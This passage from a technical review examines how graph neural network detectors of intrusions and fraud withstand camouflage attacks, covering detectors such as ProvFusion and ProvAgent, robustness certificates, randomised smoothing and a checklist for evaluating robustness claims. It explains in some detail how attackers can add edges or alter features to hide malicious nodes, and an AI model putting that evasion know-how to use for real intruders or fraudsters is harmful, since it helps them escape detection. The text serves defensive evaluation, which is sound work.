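The budget is also hard to interpret. The rate is a share of the whole graph, but the paper lists nodes as the unit for structure attacks and edges for feature attacks, possibly the wrong way round. The results without an attack match those for CADETS. If 50% means half of the edges in CADETS, the attacker added about 1.65 million edges, or 129 for each malicious node.

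MirGuard also did well in the other tests. When the attacker changed half of the training graph's structure, MirGuard's F1 was 0.90, compared with 0.52 to 0.63 for the other detectors. But all these attacks resemble the alterations that MirGuard trains on, and the paper doesn't describe any attack that searches for edges that would hide a node from MirGuard itself.

### ProvFusion: three scores for each node

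Yang and colleagues' detector, ProvFusion, scores each node in three ways:

- The attribute score measures how far a node's text, such as its file path or command line, lies from the text of normal nodes.
- The structure score does the same for an embedding that reflects only the types of the nodes and events around it.
- The causal score comes from a network that predicts the type of each event from the two nodes involved. A node receives the score of its worst-predicted event.

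ProvFusion converts each score to a percentile among normal nodes. Seven simple rules each combine the percentiles differently, and ProvFusion raises an alarm for a node if at least four rules flag it.

The researchers tested ProvFusion against the mimicry attack by Goyal and colleagues, using the published attack code. They don't name the dataset, but their figures imply 68 malicious nodes, as in CADETS-E3, so the first row below shows the CADETS-E3 result without an attack. The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing.

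| Added edges | Malicious nodes found | False alarms | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 9 | 0.51 |
| 3,000 | 23 | 31 | 0.38 |
| 5,000 | 22 | 34 | 0.36 |

The paper's text says that ProvFusion still found all the malicious nodes it had found before, but the figures show that it lost two. Even so, the 5,000 added edges, about 74 for each malicious node, hid almost nothing. They had a larger effect on false alarms. Yang and colleagues think the edges created odd patterns that the detector flagged. If so, some of these alarms would lead an analyst to the intruder, so calling them false is too harsh.

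The causal score probably explains most of this resistance. On CADETS-E3 without an attack, ProvFusion found the same 24 nodes when the researchers removed either of the other scores, but none when they removed the causal score. That score uses only the worst event, so ordinary events can't average it away. ProvFusion also merges all events between the same two nodes into one edge, so repeating an ordinary event has little effect.

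Voting can cause a detector to miss attacks, however. ProvFusion missed one attack on an Android device in which a malicious node had a structure score in the 99th percentile but attribute and causal scores near the 40th and 39th. An intruder may therefore be able to evade detection without looking normal in every way.

### ProvAgent: comparing behaviour with identity

If a detector measures only a node's distance to the nearest centre, an intruder can imitate whichever normal behaviour is easiest. ProvAgent limits this choice by checking whether a node behaves like the thing it claims to be. It identifies a process by its program name, a file by its file name, and a network connection by its port number. Training pulls the embeddings of nodes with the same identity together and pushes those with different identities apart.

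Each identity $c$ has a centre $\mu_c$ and a radius $R_c$ that covers about 98% of its normal examples. A node with embedding $z$ that claims identity $c$ passes only if

$$\|z-\mu_c\| \le R_c \quad \text{and} \quad \|z-\mu_c\| \le \|z-\mu_{c'}\| \ \text{ for every other identity } c'$$

A process disguised as the web server nginx would be exposed if it searched through files the way the program find does. Adding normal activity from a third program could make the mismatch worse.

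ProvAgent confuses some programs that behave alike. For example, sleep (which waits) and mv (which moves files) make nearly the same calls to the operating system. Partly for this reason, ProvAgent raised 1,941 false alarms on the CADETS-E3 dataset while finding 19 malicious nodes. ProvFusion raised one false alarm and found 24 malicious nodes.

ProvAgent passes its alarms to a group of language models that investigate related events. For one attack on CADETS-E3, the detector alone found two of eight signs of the intrusion, and the investigation raised this to four or five, depending on the language model. An intruder therefore has to avoid triggering even a few alarms, because investigating one may reveal other signs of the attack.

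Yan and colleagues used the same mimicry attack on CADETS-E3 and report that detection remained stable. They show the result only as a chart, so there are no exact figures to compare with the 19 nodes found before the attack.

Comparing results across these papers is risky because they label the data differently. Sang and colleagues count 12,846 malicious nodes in CADETS, while Yang and colleagues count 68. MAGIC's alarms were 94% correct with the longer list, but with the shorter one it raised 22 correct alarms and about 16,500 false ones.

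### Attacks designed for other detectors

ProvFusion and ProvAgent both withstood an attack designed to fool detectors that summarise whole graphs, but an attack designed for them might still work. On LANL, an attacker that optimised against the detector itself needed only two edges to evade it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap in testing and call for attacks that adapt to detectors like theirs. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban (2026) also point out that earlier evasion methods largely overlooked advanced detectors that score individual nodes.

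An adaptive test would need a different search for each defence. Against MirGuard, the search should minimise the distance to the nearest cluster centre. Against ProvFusion, it should minimise the number of votes rather than any single score. Against ProvAgent, it should add only activity that fits the process's claimed identity, because ProvAgent handles mismatched activity well.

A test that only adds edges also does not cover attacks that replace actions, and Li and colleagues report that FLASH failed to withstand these. To cover them, an evaluator has to carry out the same intrusion in several ways on a test machine and record a new log each time. This also avoids a weakness of editing a finished graph, where a researcher can insert an event without the other events it would cause on a real computer.

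## Proving that no attack within the budget succeeds

If an attack designed for ProvFusion or ProvAgent also failed, its search might have been poor. Liu and colleagues, whose verifier GNNEV checks GNNs exactly, stress that failing to find an attack doesn't mean a network is robust. A robustness certificate is stronger evidence because it proves that no change within a stated budget alters the detector's decision.

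Attacks and certificates approach the same number from opposite sides:

$$\text{proven lower limit} \ \le\ \min_{G' \in \mathcal{B}(G)} s_\theta(v; G') \ \le\ \text{score after the best known attack}$$

Suppose the detector flags scores above 1, and a proof gives a lower limit on the target's score under any attack within the budget. If that limit is 1.1, no such attack can hide the target. If the best known attack lowers the score to 0.9, the detector has failed. If the limit is 0.6 and the best known attack lowers the score only to 1.4, we don't know whether another attack within the budget could hide the target. Lipschitz bounds on how far an embedding can move give limits of this kind, but they are often too loose to settle the question.

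### Exact verification

GNNEV closes the gap by turning the question into constraints for a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying all of them or proves that none exist. The constraints are:

1. Every feature of every node within reach of the target stays in its allowed range.
2. Every edge that the attacker may flip has a variable that is 1 if they flip it and 0 otherwise. These variables add up to no more than the edge budget, with a separate limit for each node.
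3. Each layer's output is what the trained weights produce from the layer before.
4. Some other class scores at least as high as the class that the network originally predicted.

Any solution is a working attack that the tester can inspect. If there is no solution, the network is robust for that node and budget.

Before calling the solver, GNNEV calculates the range within which each value can move. In the running example, no available account lies more than 2 units beyond the centre, so three new edges can bring the target's distance no lower than 1.125. This is still outside the alarm radius of 1, so this step alone rules out every three-edge attack.

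In a trained network, these ranges widen with every layer and may become too wide to show whether an attack can succeed. GNNEV then gives the solver only the last layer, using the ranges in place of everything before it. If this looser problem has no solution, the proof is complete. Otherwise, GNNEV adds the layer before, and continues back to the input if necessary.

Liu and colleagues tested three-layer networks with 32 values per hidden embedding and allowed five minutes per node. They sampled 1,000 nodes from each of two datasets, Amazon and YelpChi, all with 2 to 200 nodes within three steps. The average Amazon user has about 29 neighbours on the edges used in the study, so the Amazon sample probably consists mostly of users with few connections.

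The tests also covered far fewer additions than deletions. The attacker could delete any existing edge but could add only one randomly chosen edge into each node. GNNEV finished all the addition tests on both fraud datasets, but a fraudster could choose from thousands of other edges. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the computation grows quickly with the number of edges the attacker may flip.

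### What a single change did on Amazon

GNNEV found a fraudster on Amazon whom the network classified as honest after a single change, either a different username length or one added edge.

Liu and colleagues also report successful attacks on 29.1% of Amazon nodes with mean aggregation. The attack could set the username length to anything from 1 to 10 but could not change edges. The sample included honest users as well as fraudsters, and a false alarm counts as a success, so the figure isn't the share of fraudsters who escaped. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether the attack could also change the neighbours' username lengths, which the method allows. If it could, some of these attacks would require control of other people's accounts.

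Other attributes had even larger effects. When one attribute could take any value between its lowest and highest in the data, predictions changed for up to 75.8% of nodes. On YelpChi, 13 of the 32 attributes could each change the prediction for about half of the nodes. A real fraudster may be unable to make many of these attribute changes.

### Voting over subgraphs

Another approach is to change the detector so that its robustness is easier to prove. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) uses a hash function to assign each edge to a group based on the identifiers of its two nodes. Each group's edges, together with all the graph's nodes, form a subgraph. The same GNN classifies the target in every subgraph, and the majority label is the final prediction. Since each edge belongs to only one subgraph, adding or deleting an edge can change at most one vote.

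Suppose that 24 of 30 subgraphs vote "fraud" and 6 vote "normal". Each edit can move one vote from fraud to normal, which reduces the lead of 18 by two. The certified number of edits is

$$M = \left\lfloor \frac{c_{\text{fraud}} - c_{\text{normal}} - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $c$ counts the votes, and $t$ is 0 if a tie counts as fraud and 1 if it counts as normal. The detector therefore withstands any nine edits in the first case and any eight in the second, however much the attacker knows.

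Each certified edit uses up two votes, so 30 subgraphs can certify at most 15 edits. Li and Wang report that about 70% of nodes in citation and product networks were correctly classified and certified against 200 edits, which requires at least 400 subgraphs.

Dividing the graph so finely leaves few edges in each subgraph. A fraudulent account with four neighbours has a neighbour in at most four of 30 subgraphs, and in the rest the GNN can use only the account's own features. Even a review with 25 neighbours, the average for YelpChi's same-month edges, has none of them in about 43% of the subgraphs. The vote may therefore classify a fraudster with ordinary features as benign even without an attack.

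On ordinary classification tasks, accuracy fell only slightly. On a network of 2.4 million Amazon products, it fell from 72% to 68% with 80 subgraphs, and the time for a test run rose from 1.1 to 107 seconds.

Injected accounts require dividing the graph differently, because one account with many edges can appear in many subgraphs. Li and Wang treat each edge as two one-way messages and put all messages from the same account into the same subgraph. A new account can then influence others in only one subgraph, however many edges it has. MonTi, the attack that hides gangs, added an average of 52 nodes and 2,356 edges per gang on GossipCop-S. If every subgraph votes "fraud", certifying against an attack of that size would take at least 4,712 subgraphs when dividing by edge, but only 104 when dividing by sender.

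Li and Wang describe their guarantee as covering arbitrary changes, including changes to features, but it doesn't cover a fraudster who edits their own profile. Their proof relies on the fact that a node without outgoing edges can't affect other nodes. The target's own features, however, are present in every subgraph, so changing them can flip every vote. Hiding the target's features in most subgraphs would fix this, but most votes would then not depend on the profile.

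*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) extends voting to attacks on the training data. A separate classifier is trained on each subgraph, so an edited training edge can alter only one classifier. If the graph is divided by sender, the edited edge can alter two, because it carries a message in each direction. The gap for features remains, since every classifier learns from the features of all labelled nodes.

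Their results on Cora-ML also show that a certificate can understate a model's robustness. Only 58.8% of nodes were correctly classified and certified against 25 edits, but 66.1% were still correctly classified after an actual attack with 40 edits.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses thousands of random copies of the graph instead of fixed subgraphs. It makes each copy by deleting each existing edge with probability $p_-$ and adding each missing edge with probability $p_+$. A GNN classifies the target in each copy, and the majority label is the prediction. The certificate works because a few edits by an attacker barely change the distribution of copies.

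In the simplest case, the noise only deletes edges. Suppose it deletes 80% of them, and the target gets the label "fraud" in 95% of copies. If the attacker adds two edges, both disappear in $0.8^2$, or 64%, of copies, and the attack has no effect there. At least $0.64 \times 0.95$, or 61%, of all copies therefore still give the target the label "fraud". That is a majority, so the detector flags the target. With three added edges, the guaranteed share drops to 49% and the proof fails. Because the 95% is estimated from a random sample of copies, the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

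Bi-RS, a smoothing method for injected nodes, deletes whole nodes as well as edges. If it deletes 90% of nodes and 70% of edges, a new account with five edges keeps at least one in about 8% of copies. Seven such accounts have no effect in about 54% of copies, so the detector still outputs "fraud" for at least 52% of all copies. Bi-RS is slow because it classifies 50,000 copies. On Cora-ML, Li and Wang measured 1,658 seconds for Bi-RS and about 7 seconds for voting.

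Certifying against 20 added edges by deletion alone would require deleting about 97% of the graph. Smoothing methods therefore also add random edges, so that the attacker's edges no longer stand out. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can reduce accuracy. With $p_+ = 0.2$, a node in Cora-ML gained about 560 random neighbours, up from about six originally, and accuracy fell to 14%, about the same as guessing among the seven classes.

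To fix this, they repair each copy before classifying it. A small model predicts from the nodes' features which pairs should share an edge, then removes unlikely edges and adds likely ones. The table shows the percentage of nodes classified correctly, first without an attack and then with a certificate against 20 added edges. T-Finance is a real transaction network, and AMLSim contains simulated money laundering.

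| Dataset | Smoothing, no attack | Smoothing, certified | With repair, no attack | With repair, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 14.7 | 14.7 | 70.9 | 70.9 |
| Cora-ML | 14.0 | 14.0 | 75.0 | 71.2 |
| T-Finance | 36.8 | 16.9 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| AMLSim | 50.9 | 50.9 | 75.5 | 74.4 |

With repair, certification barely reduces accuracy. A likely reason is that the repaired graph depends mostly on the features, which the certificate assumes the attacker doesn't change. The repair itself might connect a fraudster with an honest-looking profile to honest neighbours.

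The results for T-Finance and AMLSim also cover illicit and honest accounts together. If 5% of accounts are illicit, a detector that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate, and no attack can change its decisions. For camouflage, the useful figure is the share of illicit accounts that the detector provably still catches under attack, at a stated false positive rate.

AuditVotes can also discard votes in which the GNN has low confidence. Lai and colleagues state that any such filter preserves the certificate, but they overlook that an attacker can change how many votes the filter discards. In the example with two added edges, suppose the filter discards half of the votes on the original graph and all the others are for "fraud". Their theorem certifies the target, because the 64% of copies without the attacker's edges outnumber the other 36%. But if the GNN predicts "normal" with high confidence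 whenever at least one of those edges is present, "normal" gets votes from 36% of copies and "fraud" from only 32%, so the attack succeeds. Calculating the shares from all copies, including those with discarded votes, would fix this. The results in the table don't use the filter.

### When the detector outputs a score

These certificates are for classifiers, which compare the scores of several classes instead of comparing one score with a threshold. A tester can adapt the methods to anomaly scores if the detector and threshold stay fixed. In exact verification, the fourth constraint would require the anomaly score to be at or below the threshold. For a detector that encloses normal nodes in a sphere, that means $\|h-c\|^2 \le r^2$.

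The detector could vote by taking the median of the subgraphs' scores. With 31 subgraphs, the median is the 16th-lowest score. Three edge edits can change at most three scores, so the new median can't be below the original 13th-lowest score. If that score is above the threshold, no three edits can hide the target.

The proof becomes harder if the threshold depends on the edited graph. An operator who always investigates the top 5% of scores may miss a target whose own score hasn't changed, because the attacker has raised the scores of other accounts. A certificate would have to bound those increases too.

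Unsupervised training also breaks the voting guarantee against injected accounts. In most subgraphs, a new account has no outgoing edges and can't directly affect other nodes' embeddings. But if the detector trains on all nodes, the new account's embedding still influences the centre, the radius and the weights in every subgraph. The guarantee still holds against edge edits if the operator trains a separate detector on each subgraph, because each edit then affects only one subgraph.

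None of the GNN certificates described here covers unsupervised detection of anomalous nodes, and the four earlier methods in Li and Wang's comparison also certify classifiers. TCCM's guarantee applies to records without edges. CB-RBM's separation theorem concerns nodes in a graph, but only their average scores, so it can't certify that a particular node stays flagged.

### FRAUDAR's bound on hidden fraud

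An older detector that needs neither labels nor a GNN has a different kind of guarantee. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, search for a group of users and products with unusually many reviews between them. Fake accounts have to review the products they are paid to promote, and adding honest-looking reviews elsewhere doesn't remove the paid ones. Without prior suspicions about individual accounts, the score of a group $S$ is

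$$g(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j) \in S} \frac{1}{\ln(d_j+5)}$$

The sum covers the reviews that users in the group wrote about products in the group. Here $d_j$ is the total number of reviews of product $j$, and $|S|$ is the number of users and products together. The logarithm gives less weight to reviews of popular products.

Suppose 50 fake accounts all review the same ten products, which have no other reviews. The group's score is $500/(60 \ln 55)$, or 2.08. If each account then reviews 100 popular products outside the group, nothing in the formula changes, so the score is still 2.08. For the same reason, fraudsters gain nothing from the old reviews of honest accounts they have hijacked.

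Checking every possible group would take too long, so FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the user or product that contributes least. It returns the highest-scoring group it encounters, which is guaranteed to score at least half as much as the best group in the graph. If the returned group scores $\hat g$, no fraudulent group can score more than $2\hat g$.

This limits how many paid reviews can exist. Suppose a group has $m$ fake accounts and $n$ products, and the fake accounts wrote at least a share $\lambda$ of each product's reviews. No product then has more than $m/\lambda$ reviews, so the number of paid reviews $E$ satisfies

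$$E \ \le\ 2\hat g\,(m+n)\,\ln\!\left(\frac{m}{\lambda}+5\right)$$

If $\hat g$ is 0.8 and the 50 accounts wrote at least half of the reviews of their ten products, there can be at most 446 paid reviews out of a possible 500.

The bound is this loose partly because of the factor of two. It also depends on the honest part of the graph. A dense group of genuine fans raises $\hat g$, and the bound then allows more fraud. The bound also requires a minimum value for $\lambda$, because honest reviews of the promoted products lower the group's score. If honest customers wrote as many reviews of each product as the fake accounts did, the score in the example would fall from 2.08 to 1.79.

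Fraudsters can lower the score much further by using more accounts. If 500 accounts each write one of the 500 paid reviews, the score falls to 0.24. Small groups also score low. If the kettle has no other reviews, the kettle and the three accounts that praised it score only 0.36, so FRAUDAR would return any denser group of genuine fans instead.

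## Running the evaluation and reading its result

Few operators can prove that their detector withstands camouflage, so most have to attack it themselves and see how many anomalies escape. A sound evaluation takes six steps:

1. Set the alarm threshold on clean data.
2. Choose targets that the detector currently flags, some with few neighbours and some with many.
3. Attack each target with a range of budgets, from one edge to about twice its number of neighbours.
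4. Design the attack for this particular detector, including any defence built into it.
5. Retrain the detector on the edited graph if the real system would do so.
6. Report the share of targets that escape at each budget.

### Threshold, targets and budgets

The threshold should come from honest accounts outside the training data, for instance the score that 5% of them exceed. A tester who lowers it after seeing the scores under attack will catch more of the disguised accounts, but an operator unaware of the attack couldn't do this. If the real system resets its threshold daily, the tester should apply the same rule to the edited graph.

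Targets have to be anomalies that the detector catches before the attack, because otherwise its ordinary misses count as successful attacks. *SAGE-5GC* (2026), a set of guidelines for testing anomaly detectors in 5G networks, uses the evasion rate, the share of modified attack samples that the detector classifies as benign. This rate isolates the attack's effect only if the detector flagged every sample before modification.

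The mix of targets also affects the result. Many studies follow Nettack's selection of ten nodes that the model classifies confidently, ten that it barely gets right and 20 chosen at random. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* adds the ten nodes with the most neighbours and the ten with the fewest. Attacks fooled undefended GNNs on only 5% to 28% of the nodes with the most neighbours, so a sample with few such nodes makes attacks look stronger. It's best to report each group separately.

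*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* sets attack budgets as a percentage of the target's degree, up to 200%. With a 70% budget, an attacker can change seven edges of a node with ten neighbours. Percentage budgets make targets with different degrees comparable, but accounts with few or no neighbours also need absolute budgets, such as one, two, five and ten new reviews.

For each target $v$ and budget $\Delta$, the tester keeps the lowest score $s_v^*(\Delta)$ that any attack reached with at most $\Delta$ edits. If $T$ is the set of targets and $\tau$ the threshold, the share hidden is

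$$H(\Delta) = \frac{\left|\{v \in T : s_v^*(\Delta) \le \tau\}\right|}{|T|}$$

This share can't fall as the budget grows, because an attacker doesn't have to use the whole budget. A better search might hide more targets, so $H(\Delta)$ is a lower limit on the damage. The estimate is also imprecise when there are few targets. If an attack hides none of 20 randomly chosen targets, it could still work on up to 14% of similar accounts, at 95% confidence.

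### Attacks designed for the defence

Researchers often test a new defence only with attacks designed for an undefended GNN. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* surveyed 49 defences and found that almost none had been tested against one. It also presents adaptive attacks for seven well-known defences. Robustness, measured by how much accuracy a model keeps over a range of attack budgets, was on average 40% lower under these attacks than under standard ones. Almost half of the defences did worse than an ordinary GCN.

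Several of these defences relied on a property typical of earlier attacks. Jaccard-GCN, for example, deletes edges between nodes with very different features, because earlier attacks tended to add such edges. An attacker who knows this adds only edges that pass the filter. The first working attack took about half an hour to develop.

Evaluating SVD-GCN took three days. SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only the graph's broad patterns, so most added edges disappear. The attack estimates how much of each possible edge the simplification would preserve and prioritises the edges it would preserve most. On the citation network Cora-ML, changing 2% of the edges reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy below 24%.

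The study recommends starting with attacks that need little compute, such as reusing edits that worked on a similar model or trying each flip on its own and keeping the best, and then moving to gradient attacks. If part of the defence blocks the gradients, the tester can replace or remove that part during the search, but has to restore it before measuring the result. The search also needs an objective that, like MonTi's, counts only the targets that the detector still catches.

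The edited graphs are also published as a quick first test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of them isn't robust, but one that passes them all may still fail against an attack designed to defeat it.

Even a careful gradient attack can miss much more damaging edits. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi et al., 2025) searches without gradients, starting with many random sets of edge flips. It measures the model's accuracy after each set, keeps the most damaging ones, combines parts of them, and randomly replaces some flips. Repeating these steps lowered accuracy by about 11% more, on average, than the best previous attack. The method needs only the model's outputs, so a tester could use it to minimise the number of targets above an alarm threshold, a count that has no useful gradient.

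Adaptive testing is still not standard. Bayram and Cordy's white-box test of CB-RBM is one of the few adaptive tests of an anomaly detector. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* leaves out attacks designed to bypass each defence's main mechanism. In its tests, GNNGuard limited the average misclassification rate to about 5% when attackers changed one edge, but it was one of the seven defences that had proved weaker under adaptive attacks.

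Two other results from the benchmark are reasons for caution. A simple attack that picks edges using only degrees and features, without a model, did the most damage in 19 of 45 evasion tests on defended networks. This suggests that the more elaborate attacks were poorly suited to those defences. On one graph, GNNGuard deleted every edge, so no attack on the edges had any effect.

When a paper reports adaptive attacks, it's worth checking which defence they were designed for. *GPromptShield* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) protects a pre-trained GNN by adding learned corrections to the features of suspicious nodes, including those that have few neighbours or differ from their neighbours. The paper reports good results under adaptive attacks, but describes these attacks as ones that other researchers designed for seven earlier types of defence. An attacker targeting GPromptShield would look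 for edges that avoid its criteria for suspicious nodes.

If a defence includes an alarm for attacked inputs, the tester should vary how much weight the attack gives to avoiding that alarm, as Kumar and Mishra did with their two-sided density test. If the attack ignores the alarm, the test shows only how well the alarm detects attackers who don't try to avoid it.

### When the system retrains

Test results from a fixed detector can be wrong for one that the operator regularly retrains. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, one attack changed a single edge for each target on Squirrel, a graph in which neighbouring nodes tend to belong to different classes. With the defence RUNG, the model misclassified 1.9% of the targets when it stayed fixed and 20.5% when the researchers retrained it on the edited graph.

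Training involves random choices, so some targets may change label after retraining even without an attack. The tester should therefore also retrain on the unedited graph, report how many targets escape there, and repeat both retrainings with several random seeds. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* reports that its first edits against a defence called ProGNN worked only if training used the same seed as the attacker's copy. Planning the attack on several copies with different seeds solved this.

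### Random noise as a test of robustness

*AC2L-GAD* (Berahmand, Forouzandeh and colleagues, 2026) tests its detector on the citation network Cora by randomly flipping up to 20% of the edges, or by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.2 to the features. AUROC fell from 0.931 to 0.843 with the most edge flips and to 0.875 with the most feature noise, and competing detectors lost more. These results are useful evidence of how the detector handles random errors in the data, but not of how it would handle an attacker who chooses the changes.

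Cora has 2,708 nodes and 5,429 edges, so a budget of 20% of the edges is about 1,086 flips. Each flip affects two nodes, so the average node gets 0.8 changes. If the flips fall on random pairs, fewer than 1% of nodes get four or more. An attacker with the same budget could instead give each of the 150 anomalies seven chosen edges. In the earlier example, four well-chosen edges were enough to hide a target with four neighbours, the average number in Cora.

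The feature noise is just as poorly aimed. Cora has 1,433 features, and independent noise of 0.2 in each changes the feature vector by about 7.6 in L2 norm. But in the direction that would lower the anomaly score fastest, the typical change is 0.2, and half the time it raises the score instead. An attacker could make the entire change in that direction, with about 38 times the effect.

Random edges may have the opposite effect to camouflage. AC2L-GAD scores a node by the distance between its embedding and the average embedding of its neighbours. A random new neighbour is usually unlike the node, so it tends to raise the score. Much of the fall in AUROC may therefore come from normal nodes that now look anomalous. A camouflage attacker would add neighbours with embeddings like the target's. If the embeddings did not change, adding four such neighbours to a target that already had four would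 halve its score.

Performance under random noise is an average over mostly harmless changes, so it does not bound the damage that the worst change within the same budget could do. Randomised smoothing also uses noise but gives a provable bound, whereas Berahmand and colleagues measure only how well the detector ranks nodes in noisy graphs. They also report that 42% of the anomalies their detector misses are camouflaged.

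Wei, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Evidential Learning for Anomaly Detection*, similarly claim that their detector, GEL, is highly robust. They test it by deleting random edges and adding feature noise, and they also train it with both kinds of change. When they deleted 10% of the edges, GEL and most of the competing detectors found more anomalies than before, so this deletion is a poor substitute for an attack.

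### Why AUROC can hide a successful attack

Suppose a site has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are fraudulent. The threshold flags 80 of the fraudulent accounts and 5% of the 9,900 honest ones. An attacker then hides 10 of those 80 without changing the honest accounts' scores.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 495 | 495 |
| Frauds caught | 80 | 70 |
| Total alerts | 575 | 565 |
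| Share of all frauds caught | 80% | 70% |
| Share of the ten targets caught | 100% | 0% |
| AUROC | 0.950 | 0.941 |

Every target has escaped detection, but the number of alerts has fallen by less than 2%. If false alarms were independent, their number would typically vary by about 20 between samples of this size, so nobody would notice ten missing alerts. If the site always investigated the 575 highest scores, the number of alerts wouldn't change.

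AUROC hardly changes because it averages over all 100 frauds. If $m$ of $P$ anomalies used to outrank a share $a$ of honest nodes and now outrank a share $b$, it falls by

$$\frac{m}{P}\,(a-b)$$

Under the table's assumptions, the targets outranked 99% of honest accounts before the attack and 90% afterwards, so AUROC falls by $0.1 \times 0.09$, or 0.009. The targets still rank as more suspicious than most accounts, but they no longer trigger an alarm. Hiding a single fraud in this way would lower AUROC by only 0.0009. BinarizedAttack's edits likewise had a smaller effect on GAL's AUROC than on the targets' anomaly probabilities.

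### When anomalies are very rare

A detector can have a high AUROC yet catch no anomalies, even before an attack. In *GAD in the Wild*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors under more realistic conditions, including very low anomaly rates. They lowered the rates by relabelling most anomalies as normal and giving them the average features of their normal neighbours.

The table shows results for GCNAE, a GNN that detects anomalies by reconstruction, on a network of 47,712 Twitter users. The anomalies are users who spread misinformation about COVID-19. Recall is the true positive rate.

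| Share of users who are anomalous | AUROC | PR-AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.66% | 0.912 | 0.283 | 28.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.935 | 0.031 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.937 | 0.007 | 0% |

AUROC rose slightly while recall fell to zero. At the lowest anomaly rate, there are only about 47 anomalies. An AUROC of 0.937 means that, on average, an anomaly ranks below 6.3% of normal users, or about 3,000 of them, so a detector that flags only the 47 top-ranked users could easily miss every anomaly.

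Most of the other detectors also had zero recall in many of the tests at 0.1%. But the recall figures aren't comparable between detectors, because the thresholds apparently differed. HUGE-GAD found 18 of 19 anomalies in one version of the citation network PubMed with a PR-AUC of only 0.033, which is possible only if it flagged hundreds of nodes. One set of results for Credit, a dataset of credit card users, repeats the Twitter results exactly, which is probably a copying error.

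Before testing any attack, an evaluator should check how many anomalies the detector catches at the threshold it uses in practice. If it catches none, the attack has no targets to hide, so a claim of robustness is meaningless. If it catches only a few, the evaluator can add known frauds from other periods to get enough targets. This doesn't distort the test if the detector and its threshold stay fixed. But if the system retrains without labels, the training data should keep the real anomaly rate.

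The size of the network is another obstacle. On a social network with 5.8 million users, only one of the nine detectors ran on a 48 GB graphics card, and it ignores the edges. Size also limits attacks. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, only three of the seven attacks finished within 120 hours on a network of about 169,000 papers. On a large site, a tester can save time by considering only edits close enough to affect the target.

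### Checklist for a published claim of robustness

| Question | Stronger evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What did the attacker know? | The trained detector and its defence | Only an undefended GNN or one surrogate |
| How did the researchers choose the edits? | Several searches, including one without gradients, keeping the best result | Random flips, random noise or one fixed recipe |
| Which anomalies did they attack? | Ones the detector caught before, grouped by number of neighbours | All anomalies, including those it already missed |
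| What was the budget? | Edits per target, with the real actions they require | Only a percentage of all edges in the graph |
| Where was the threshold? | Set on clean data at a stated false positive rate | Chosen after the attack, or not reported |
| Did the detector retrain? | As the real system would, with a clean retraining for comparison | Always fixed, although the real system retrains |
| Did the training graph include the test nodes? | No, for a test of a fixed detector | Yes, so the model could memorise the clean graph |
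| What does the result measure? | The share of targets hidden at each budget | Only AUROC, F1 or overall accuracy |
| Was the detector useful before the attack? | It caught many anomalies at a realistic anomaly rate | It caught almost none or flagged almost everything |
| Does the graph still help under attack? | The detector beats one that ignores the graph | The paper compares only GNNs |
| Did the attacker's other accounts raise alarms? | The researchers counted alarms on new and altered accounts | They checked only the targets |
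| What supports the word "robust"? | A certificate for the stated budget, or failed adaptive attacks described as such | A failed attack presented as proof |
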